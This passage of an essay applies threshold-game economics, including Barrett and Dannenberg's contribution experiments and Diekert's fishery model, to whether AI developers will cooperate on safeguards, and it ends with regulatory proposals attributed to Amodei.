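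Each contribution is decisive when players know the threshold, but when they are uncertain of it, one contribution changes the odds of reaching it too little to seem worth the cost. If the range of possible thresholds is w chips wide, one more chip in the pool is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to the player who gives it. This exceeds the chip's €1 cost only if w is below about 16. A chip is worth €1.55 if the range is 145 to 155, so players have a reason to give it, but only €0.80 if the range is 140 to 160.

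In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrower than a certain width, but almost always failed when it was wider. Research that halves the uncertainty about a threshold may therefore do nothing for cooperation if the remaining range is still too wide.

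These were one-off games for small sums. AI developers deal with each other repeatedly, can watch some of what the others do, and answer to governments. They also disagree about the odds, which the players had no reason to do, and this probably makes it harder to reach an agreement.

### When an unknown threshold restrains rivals

Florian Diekert reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Threatening thresholds?* (2017). In his model, several users share a resource that renews fully each year but collapses for good if their total use exceeds an unknown threshold. Even without an agreement, the fear of collapse can keep their total use at the level that has proved safe.

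Suppose two fishing crews each take 35 tonnes a year from a lake. The total of 70 has proved safe, and the threshold beyond which the fishery is destroyed is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 100. A crew that takes 1 tonne more has a 1 in 30 chance of destroying the fishery and losing its 35 tonnes a year. On average, it would lose about 1.2 tonnes a year to gain 1, so a patient crew holds back out of self-interest. A single owner of the lake would also hold back, so in this case the rivalry does no harm.

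Crews hold back only if each has enough to lose. When ten crews take 7 tonnes each, a crew that takes another tonne loses only about 0.2 tonnes on average because of it, so each will want to take more. Two crews hold back if the safe total is at least 67, but ten hold back only if it is at least 91. Restraint also depends on trust. A crew that expects the other to empty the lake this year has no reason to leave any fish, so a rush to take everything can also sustain itself.

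The two results differ mainly in what happens if people do nothing. Diekert's crews are safe unless somebody advances, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players face disaster unless they pay to prevent it. Under uncertainty, none of those players can be sure that a payment will decide the outcome.

AI resembles both cases. If today's models are safe and the danger lies in building better ones, developers are like the fishing crews, and the leading developers are few enough that fear of the unknown could restrain them. But harm may appear only years after a threshold is crossed, so they can't be sure that today's models are safe. Like the chips, safeguards cost money and benefit everyone. A developer that expects to keep most of the profit from an advance while the rest of the world bears most of the loss has less reason to hold back than a crew that would lose its own fish.

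Anthropic explained that its case was weak because it couldn't prove to others that its models had crossed a threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, every player already knew that disaster would follow if the group did too little, and the groups still failed. If AI developers are in a similar position, a conclusive test would not be enough to make them cooperate, because it would show that a model had passed a capability threshold but leave the location of the true threshold as uncertain as before.

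Changing the incentives could work where better evidence doesn't. In the chip game, a fine of €1 for each chip kept would make contributing worthwhile, however uncertain the threshold. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are somewhat similar. Mathur reports that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of a model whose risks they consider unacceptable, which would bind his competitors as well as his own company.
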